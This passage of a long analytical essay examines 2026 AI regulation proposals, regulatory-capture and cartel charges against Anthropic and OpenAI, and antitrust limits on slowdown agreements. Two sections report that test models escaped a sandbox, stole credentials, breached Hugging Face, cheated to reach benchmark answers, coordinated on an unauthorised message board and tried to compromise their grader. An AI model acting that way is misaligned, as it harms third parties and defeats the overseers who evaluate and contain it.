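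**Amodei's testing agency.** Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models should be regulated in something like the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency because, he explained, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, and a law written too early might have required useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He thought Mythos had settled the matter. It is awkward that his best evidence for regulation was his own company's product, though the NSA and Ng had also taken the model seriously.

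A framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover rich newcomers with little revenue, closing a gap in California's SB 53. The revenue threshold is high enough to spare small companies but would still cover firms far smaller than the leaders. Press reports in August put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $65 billion, 130 times the threshold.

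Developers would first test their own models and publish the results. Within six months of the law's passage, they would also have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and publish a critique. Anthropic did not settle who would pay the evaluators, but suggested government money or a common industry fund. It also worried that companies would shop for lenient evaluators, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. That would be a useful protection against capture, because a developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator has considerable influence over the result.

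Anthropic's framework is milder than the essay. An aircraft can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified it, which amounts to a licence. The framework offers policymakers a range of options. Under one of the weaker ones, the agency could act only on specified violations and would have to sue to stop a release. Whether the framework amounts to licensing depends on which option a legislature chooses. Either way, Sacks had a better case against Anthropic than in October 2025, when the company was defending a transparency law that changed little about what it did.

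Two provisions could hurt open-weight developers or imitators. The first allows action against a model found to pose a significant risk of catastrophe as deployed, even with its safeguards in place. Users can strip the safeguards from a published model, so an evaluator would presumably have to judge it without them. Meta could then fail the evaluation with a model no more dangerous than one Anthropic was selling. The second asks developers to monitor for unauthorised distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of theirs, and to report it to the government and to each other. This may improve security, but it also protects incumbents from cheaper competitors. On preemption, by contrast, Anthropic wanted Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a law at least as strong.

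In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI industry would probably provide most of the money, so that the body could afford top engineers and enough computing power for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open source. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that independent members should hold a majority and that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

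The body would use benchmarks, which it would update regularly, to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, which would in effect be a licensing requirement. The requirement could apply to open and closed models from any country. Less capable models, such as those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

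The body would develop its tests in consultation with the leading laboratories until it had the skill to write its own and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Of the three plans, this one runs the greatest risk of capture in Dal Bó's sense, because the regulated firms would pay for the body and help write its first tests. An independent majority on the board would help, though many people qualified to serve on it have worked for the companies or may want to.

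Defining the frontier by benchmarks avoids the old problem of small developers coming under the rules merely because computing gets cheaper. But Hassabis also told Axios that today's cyber capabilities, and worse ones, could be in open models beyond any government's control within 18 months. If the benchmarks rise with the best models, an open model with those capabilities might be exempt when it appears. The body would have to choose between raising the benchmarks with the frontier, which protects entrants, and tying them to dangerous capabilities, which may not.

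On 17 June, Sam Altman suggested an international forum to set AI standards at a lunch with the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Two weeks later he set out the proposal in the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a US-led body of government representatives, independent experts and others that would establish standards and analyse risks. It would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, as one model. He wrote that laboratories develop the technology but "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" (quoted in Reece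 2026).

SiliconANGLE's account mentions neither a source of money nor an exemption for small developers. The incentive is unusual because the forum would enforce its standards by controlling access to frontier models and markets. A company building products on those models might have to join, whatever its size, and the laboratories supplying the models would be ones that helped propose the forum. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the companies' offer to share oversight with governments, if governments and civil society also helped set the standards. Hall, in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, considered a US-led forum better than nothing but wanted an international agency, arguing that a handful of companies or powerful states should not decide the technology's direction.

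OpenAI also published a plan for the United States, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), found that the plan specified preemption far more fully than the tests, the thresholds or the people who would apply them. If Congress adopted the plan as written, it would remove state laws before working out their replacement. That risk is closer to corrosive capture than to a cartel. Yet in July Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief of global affairs, praised the laws of California, New York and Illinois as progress toward a common baseline, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because it was a state law.

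| | FAA-style testing | FINRA-style standards body | US-led international forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the testing | Undecided: government money or a common industry fund | Mostly the industry | No funder named |
| Who is exempt | Developers with no model above 10^25 FLOP, or with both AI revenue and research spending below the limits | Developers of models below the benchmark thresholds | No exemption described |
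| Who sets the tests | Developers and independent evaluators, under government standards | The body, at first in consultation with the laboratories | The forum |
| What happens to a model that fails | The government blocks it or sues to block it, depending on the option chosen | Nothing binding at first; later, no deployment in the US | Members who break the rules lose access to the technology |

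All of the plans resemble what Altman asked the Senate for in 2023, so the motive claim looks stronger here than it did in the fight over SB 1047. None of the companies asked for a gatekeeper in their letters on that bill. In 2026, two chief executives wanted one for the whole American market, though both offered exemptions, which a company afraid of small rivals would not be expected to do. Axios observes that certification would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers than for big companies. That is true of start-ups whose models reach the frontier, but the published exemptions would spare most of the others.

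### The Hugging Face breach

In July, two OpenAI models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large share of the world's open-weight models, during a test of their hacking ability. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) summarises OpenAI's first account. The models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system. They escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, by finding a previously unknown vulnerability that gave them internet access. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to reach the answers to the benchmark OpenAI was testing them on. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible.

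People worried about catastrophic risk read this as evidence of real danger, since the models had gone beyond the limits their operators set, which they shouldn't do if the warnings were largely invented. The harm also reached a company that had nothing to do with the test. Several outside safety experts told Fortune that the episode might have crossed the threshold OpenAI's own policy calls "critical". According to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported on the day OpenAI confirmed the breach that every model it had ever tested had tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations. The institute is a government body that sells no models, so it doesn't have the interest that makes Altman's or Amodei's warnings suspect.

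The other reading is that OpenAI built a bad test. Its engineers told capable hacking systems to hack, scored them on the result and put them in a flawed sandbox. On this view the models had no plan of their own and were using the skills under test to get a high score. OpenAI's response gives this reading some support. By mid-August it had paused part of its training for two weeks and was introducing tighter sandboxes and closer monitoring, as a laboratory would if its containment had been weak.

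The sandbox was clearly inadequate, but that doesn't mean there was no danger. The models had to discover the flaw themselves, and a weaker model in the same sandbox would probably have stayed inside. Developers will also make mistakes again. But breaking into a company to pass a test is a long way from killing people. The breach is good evidence against Cruz's 2024 remark that the dangers were all theoretical, at least for cyberattacks, and much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction. It is also weak evidence about companies' motives, since no company would have chosen to prove its point this way.

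### Two letters in one week

By the end of the month, the industry had published two open letters with conflicting aims. The first responded to reports that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had just released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the best American ones and that anyone could download.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared on 24 July. Microsoft led it, and 235 companies and organisations signed (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), including Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Google, Y Combinator and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI added its name later. The signatories argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few providers creates "single points of failure" and weakens competition. They said open models let many researchers examine a model's behaviour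 and develop safeguards. This claim is more careful than Casado's false claim in 2023 that researchers could see why a model behaves as it does. The signatories also defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique.

The list of names is a problem for the simplest version of the capture argument. In 2023, Microsoft had called for licensing of models and data centres, and Ng and LeCun had accused large companies of wanting to suppress open source. Three years later, most of those companies were publicly defending it, for reasons of their own. Forlini points out that more open models mean more customers for Nvidia's chips, that companies like Replit, which builds its service on other firms' models, want cheap suppliers, and that OpenAI may have feared that the government would decide which models companies could offer.

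Anthropic did not sign. After some pressure, Amodei published a statement on 27 July saying that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calling such a ban protectionist and ineffective. He preferred limits on chip exports to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and stronger safety tests for both open and closed models. The statement directly denies LeCun's allegation of November 2025, and it limits what the company can ask for later without embarrassment. But the tests Amodei proposed could still keep a powerful open model off the market if its developer couldn't show that the model was safe without its safeguards.

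Amodei also disagreed with the letter about security. The signatories believed that open models strengthen defence, while he thought it at least as likely that broad access to powerful capabilities would help attackers more. Ng took a position between the two in his June letter, expecting attackers to have an opening at first and defenders to win eventually. This suggests that which side benefits more depends on how quickly people can patch their software.

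The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July with 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Jack Clark, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The signatories feared that AI systems would soon do so much of the work of building their successors that people could no longer understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one.

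They went to the government because they believed no company could slow down alone without losing ground to less careful rivals, so someone had to verify that all of them had slowed. Someone worried about capture may notice that a joint slowdown supervised by the state could also keep the leaders ahead. Most of the signatories work for those leaders, and many presumably own shares in them. But the slowdown would fall on the leading companies, and those behind could catch up unless the rules held them back too. The Internet Governance Project objected instead that any such effort would need China's cooperation, yet Anthropic wanted to deny China advanced chips. Amodei returned to pacing in an essay in September.

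### "A DMV for AI"

In August, Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic on the All-In podcast, which he still co-hosted. The investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks called the reported prediction "hubristic". An Anthropic spokeswoman called Baker's claim "complete and utter nonsense".

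*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes Amodei's long reply on X. Amodei thought that Silicon Valley libertarians treat all regulation as capture, that many people elsewhere treat it as a check on corporate power, and that the right view depends on what a rule contains. He said Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage, and cited the exemptions for companies with low revenue or training costs. He granted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because computing is expensive, and argued that open models only partly solve this, since people still need computers to run them.

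The exemptions in Anthropic's June framework support his point about small developers, but they are less help to a start-up that builds on a large company's open model.

Sacks answered that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the state motor-vehicle departments that Americans associate with long queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, pulled ahead. This was a more useful objection than the charge of capture, because it doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. Agencies do build up backlogs, and Hassabis's 30 days could easily become 90 if the testers were short of staff. But if Sacks is right about the queue, it would first delay Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the supposed beneficiaries of capture, while exempt start-ups released their models without waiting.

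Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, defended the comparison, arguing that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars, and that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food rules. He accepted that big chains find it easier to comply. Restaurants favour his argument, however, because opening one costs little compared with training a frontier model. A rule that removes one restaurant in ten still leaves a competitive market, while one that removes one frontier developer in ten might remove the only one that publishes its weights. The car industry is a closer match, and Kahn thinks regulation is not the main reason it is concentrated.

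Sacks summed up the disagreement by writing that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks's own side thinks it "too powerful to centralize". This is unfair to Amodei, who had said he wanted to leave room for open models. But Sacks conceded that the technology is powerful enough for it to matter who controls it, which Andreessen had not done when he compared AI with a toaster.

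## September to December 2026: the cartel charge

In September 2026 the leaders of the AI industry began to say that they should slow down, and their critics began to call them a cartel. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for at most four months, resigned and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports that his post received 165 million views. The next day, according to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Altman had asked for licences in 2023 and called advance approval "disastrous" in 2025, so his company had now moved at least partway back to its 2023 position.

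### Amodei's first essay on pacing

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to spend money on safety and also slow their models' improvement so that safety work could keep up. He mentioned in passing that his earlier calls for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture.

Two things had persuaded him. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he thought was starting to happen across the industry. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, which had turned out to be much larger than OpenAI's first account suggested. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents had escaped their test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and they tried to compromise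 the system that was grading them.

Amodei predicted that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could set up a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that the agents were on a test range with their safeguards switched off, and that he doesn't explain how he got from what they did to his forecast. The first objection is weak because the agents had left the test range, but the second is fair, since he gave no reasoning for the timeframe or the damage figure.

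Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would permanently admit outside evaluators and give them nearly the same access as employees, including "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did, and Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, as an example of a suitable evaluator. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, ranging from a narrow ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. He hoped to gain "even an extra year or two", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

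Altman said he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis endorsed a version of the plan. The statements were short, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman's nor Musk's was a full endorsement. Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Admitting evaluators was therefore the only thing two companies had plainly committed to.

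### Why competitors may not agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Anthropic breaks no antitrust law if it decides by itself to start training its next model in January, but if Amodei and Altman agree that neither of them will start before January, a court may see two competitors restricting output. Customers would wait longer for better models, and both companies would save a great deal on computing. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to slow innovation carries the same antitrust risk.

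A good motive doesn't make an agreement between competitors legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from bidding against each other on price because cheap bids might lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors argue that competition itself is the danger. Courts are more tolerant of joint safety standards, which makes Amodei's inspectors much easier to defend than his speed limit.

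Companies also lacked official guidance. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in July, two months before the essay, reports that in December 2024 the Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Trump administration asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and had not issued one by July. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research, but Holland & Knight considers the protection only partial.

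Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support", and wrote that for antitrust reasons it would help if the US government could "mediate or at least enable these discussions". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver.

An official's presence would not by itself make an agreement legal. The Justice Department can say in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but private parties could still sue. Congress could exempt agreements on AI safety from antitrust law. It could also order every frontier company to wait, and then there would be no agreement between competitors to challenge, because each company would be obeying the law.

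Companies are free to lobby together for a law like that, even one that hurts their rivals. The Supreme Court established this in 1961 in a case about railways that had campaigned for laws to hamper truckers, the same rivalry Stigler wrote about. Congress can therefore legally arrange a cartel that the companies could not arrange privately, which is why critics became suspicious when Amodei asked Washington to help. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao, who support strong antitrust enforcement, went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calling the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposing their own way of structuring safety talks.

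### "Go ahead"

Sacks, who had chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology since leaving the job of AI czar, answered on 13 September. Kahn reported that he had mocked Amodei's proposed regulator as "a DMV for AI" the month before. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) prints his new post. Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened them. "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel," he told them. He called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" and told the companies to stop pretending that it was independent, or that they needed its evaluators to police competitors who weren't at the frontier.

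In October 2025 he had accused Anthropic of frightening state legislators into passing laws that hurt start-ups. The new charge involves two leading companies and does not depend on harm to start-ups, because customers lose if the leaders restrict progress together.

In the post, Sacks says that no change to antitrust law is needed, but he also advises the two companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence, and such an agreement may violate the Sherman Act. His advice works only if each company slows down separately, and Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* why they may not. If one company holds back, a rival can release something better and take its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's own safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

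Sacks answered that the companies faced enormous product liability if their models enabled a serious cyberattack, and that after Hugging Face it was good business to trade some power for reliability. He may be right, but if caution is profitable on its own, the companies gain less from a cartel than his accusation assumes.

Other writers explained how the cartel would work. Townhall repeats the point that fixed costs such as audits weigh most on start-ups, and adds that liability grows with the harm a product does. It names Meta as the most exposed competitor, because Meta's open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones and would catch up if Washington didn't intervene. Il Foglio calls the plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts a constraint and then asks the state to impose it on everyone who hasn't. It says Anthropic now plays both of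 Yandle's roles, the preacher and the bootlegger.

Cartels are weakened when members promise to cut output and then cheat, and when outsiders expand. A slowdown limited to Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit Google, Meta and the Chinese laboratories, so the cartel charge depends heavily on whether the rules would reach companies behind the frontier, as Sacks assumed they would. Embedded evaluators would also solve the cheating problem, because each company could be fairly confident that the others were keeping their word. Amodei wanted them for this reason, but a cartel would too, so their usefulness doesn't reveal his motive.

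The charge also came from outside the American right. Alberto's newsletter essay, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accusing Amodei of using "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" to hold China back. On the left, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial races make the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself, particularly under the company that was winning and about to sell shares. Karpf would be satisfied by a government agency that the companies didn't control, but Sacks would strongly oppose it because he wants no new regulator.

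### The evaluators' ties to Anthropic

The claim about METR is the easiest part of the accusation to check. Sacks did not name any investors or employees in his post, but other writers did.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR, which claims to take no money from AI companies. It adds that the foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Karnofsky's job and marriage are public knowledge, but the article doesn't identify a grant that would connect him to METR. Even if Open Philanthropy did fund METR, that would not contradict METR's claim, because a foundation isn't an AI company.

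Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Townhall wrongly says that Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and large donor to AI safety work, led the round, but he only took part. This account of the round comes from Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter that shares Townhall's suspicions and had no reason to understate Moskovitz's role.

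Tallinn's money is better documented. The same newsletter lists 2025 grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes his donations: more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute and $516,000 for Encode AI. People from Encode AI, the AI Futures Project and the AI Policy Network were the first to share Coxon's resignation post. The newsletter treats the Network and the Institute as the same recipient, although the grant went to the Institute. It also acknowledges that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. These groups campaign for rules and don't inspect anyone's models.

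| Alleged tie | Who alleges it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president | The American Conservative | Correct |
| The foundation he co-founded pays for part of METR's work | The American Conservative | Unconfirmed |
| Dustin Moskovitz led Anthropic's first major funding round | Townhall | Wrong; he took part in it |
| An early Anthropic investor funds groups that campaign for AI rules | Townhall, Amuse on X | Supported by a list of grants, but the groups are not evaluators |
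| Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it | The American Conservative | Reported with a price and a term |
| Anthropic's circle directly controls the institutions that would do the regulating | Hot Air | No evidence offered |

The behaviour of Tallinn's grantees counts against the last claim in the table, which comes from Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). In October, after somebody leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress, Nathan Calvin publicly attacked the company over it. Calvin is Encode AI's general counsel and was one of the first people to share Coxon's post. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists his complaints, which include the loss of significant state laws and a very high bar for any federal official who wanted to block a model. His criticism suggests that Anthropic does not control Encode AI.

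METR's critics mostly overlooked its dependence on AI developers for access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that developers sometimes give it unreleased models and proprietary information. An evaluator that needs a company's goodwill has a reason not to offend it, whoever funds the evaluator. The policy also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and it covers METR's funding and relationships with laboratories. Such caution is ordinary for an organisation that handles trade secrets, but it means outsiders may be unable to check all of METR's ties.

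A tie would be a reason to look for favouritism in METR's work, but there isn't much sign of any. According to thezvi, METR in October questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports, while agreeing that the risk was low. A sceptic could point out that METR's most embarrassing investigation, the one on Hugging Face, concerned Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. But OpenAI and Hugging Face each published their own accounts of the incident, and Hugging Face, as the victim of the break-in, has no obvious reason to help either Anthropic or OpenAI.

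Accenture, a consulting firm, has the more worrying arrangement. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic has hired it for $1 billion over five years to evaluate Anthropic itself. Anthropic's own proposal in June had called for evaluators with no financial interest in the developer. Firms also pay their own financial auditors, but a regulator oversees those auditors and can punish them, and no such regulator existed for AI.

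Even if METR were replaced, few organisations could do the job. The guests on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discuss METR's "monopoly on trust", the $10 million available to the government's own testing centre, and the idea of jury duty for AI researchers. Choosing evaluators by lot would be awkward for companies with secrets to protect, but it would also make Sacks's objection much harder to sustain.

### What officials did

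Trump rejected the idea within days. He called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The newspaper replies that Stigler had answered this question half a century earlier, when he argued that industries seek regulation that benefits them. Trump's question assumes that the rules Amodei wanted would bankrupt the industry, which Amodei's critics denied. Trump also said that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Axios, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

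Senator Bernie Sanders instead proposed a bill to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI. Sacks had dismissed Sanders's position as "shut it all down". No bill that would have slowed the companies became law that autumn.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what they called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord was voluntary, and no court could enforce it. None of its measures slows any company down or keeps new ones out, so it gives little support to the cartel charge. It looks more like the nominal supervision that Richard Olney recommended to his railroad president. Calvin quoted Anthropic as saying afterwards that "you can't do safety from second place". The comment is odd from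 a company that wants everyone to slow down, but it is consistent with wanting everyone to slow down at the same rate.

The next day an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios described the subject as AI safety. On those reports, the investigation was not about the administration adviser's accusation that two companies were trying to form a cartel, although the FTC shares the enforcement of antitrust law with the Justice Department.

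### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel. It came about a month after he had been defending the leaked bill, and, as *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes, shortly before Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest list of the five principles he wanted Congress to adopt for companies at or near the frontier:

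1. Developers would assess risks when they start to train a new frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. A government body, or third parties it licenses, would test and audit the models. Officials could block a release, and also training or internal use, under a defined procedure.
3. Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
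4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait.
5. A model that reached a given level of ability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and officials could halt it if it didn't.

This goes well beyond what Anthropic asked for in June, because officials could now stop work inside a company before there was any product to license. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the start-up Argil, thought this power was the danger. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects companies with large legal teams to write the rules and "close the club behind them". The first complaint is stronger, because the principles cover only companies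 at or near the frontier. Most start-ups would be outside the club, but they wouldn't have to follow its rules.

The cartel charge can be tested against the fourth principle, and the result depends on which models must wait. Suppose a leading company finishes a model on 1 January and a follower finishes an equally good one on 1 March. If both must wait 90 days, the leader can use its model for research from 1 April and the follower from 30 May, so the leader keeps its two-month lead. If only the leader must wait, the follower can start on 1 March, a month ahead of the leader. Anthropic's trial of the idea, a 14-day wait, applies to models that raise the frontier, which the follower's model in this example would not do. Amodei's wording, as reported, could lead to a law like that, which would work against the leaders, or to one covering any large jump in a company's own abilities, which would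 protect them.

Measuring such a jump will be hard in any case. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Arms-control treaties could limit missiles because satellites could count them, but nobody has built an instrument that measures self-improvement. If outsiders can't measure compliance, the limit depends almost entirely on the embedded evaluators, so the dispute returns to who they are.

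Two passages answered earlier critics. Townhall had complained in September that Amodei said nothing about product liability, and Sacks had accused the companies of wanting a regulator instead of liability. Amodei now wrote that regulation should not weaken liability, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company that had failed to take reasonable care. He also wanted federal law to be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Both passages appear in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The second is hard to reconcile with the leaked bill, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. Either Amodei changed his mind during the autumn or Anthropic asked Congress for something different from what he recommends publicly. The draft bill is better evidence of the company's motives than the essay, since companies usually expect legislators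 to use what they draft.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own statement a few hours later. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, whereas Amodei wanted to limit the pace of development. A cap on capability would let competitors catch up with the leading companies, so it would be an odd request for a cartel unless its members believed that their customers and computing power would keep them ahead anyway.

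### The delays and the share offering

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve alignment and protect the weights better against theft. He said no incident had caused the delay, which he called "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and was holding back general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

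Holland & Knight notes that OpenAI paused training and slowed its development after the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the next version of its Astra model after internal safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

Critics noted that the second essay came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, in what UA.News calls the largest public offering in history. UA.News says the company raised $81.3 billion; Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* says $107.3 billion, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives the best version of the criticism. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October,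 in its filing for the offering, which listed it as a risk to investors. A month later the same delay was presented as evidence of responsibility. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the day training began.

Tech Trenches still believes that something was delayed, because a false statement in a share prospectus is legally dangerous, which makes the prospectus better evidence than an essay. The filing also makes the delay awkward as marketing, since it warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress against competitors and reduce its revenue. The share price rose about 7 percent on the morning of the essay, but an index provider was adding the stock at the close, which forced some funds to buy it. The rise therefore can't show whether investors liked the essay or were just unconcerned by a six-week delay.

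In September Sacks had said that if the companies slowed down without waiting for Washington, they would earn goodwill, and if they didn't, everyone would know it was "another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic has slowed down a little, alone and by its own account. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, so the industry was not acting together. The embedded evaluators could confirm Anthropic's delay if they have the access the company promised. Mowshowitz thinks that promise has not been fully kept. He writes that the laboratories are letting evaluators in but giving them less access than employees have, to protect intellectual property.

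## What the companies and their critics lobbied for and paid for

Sacks and his allies inferred Anthropic's motives mainly from its essays and its friends. A company's private requests to officials and its payments to political groups are usually better evidence. Some records of these go back to 2022, before Altman asked the Senate for licences.

### OpenAI in Brussels

The first to become public concerned OpenAI. On 20 June 2023, five weeks after Altman's testimony, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, described papers that Time had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the Commission's own record, they worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a label that brings strict duties on transparency, traceability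 and human oversight. In September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper with more specific requests:

- Don't classify GPT-3 or the image generator Dall-E 2 as high-risk merely because somebody could put them to a high-risk use.
- Drop an amendment that would have put that label on systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work, and rely on labelling instead.
- Let developers update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment.
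- Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions that a person then checks.

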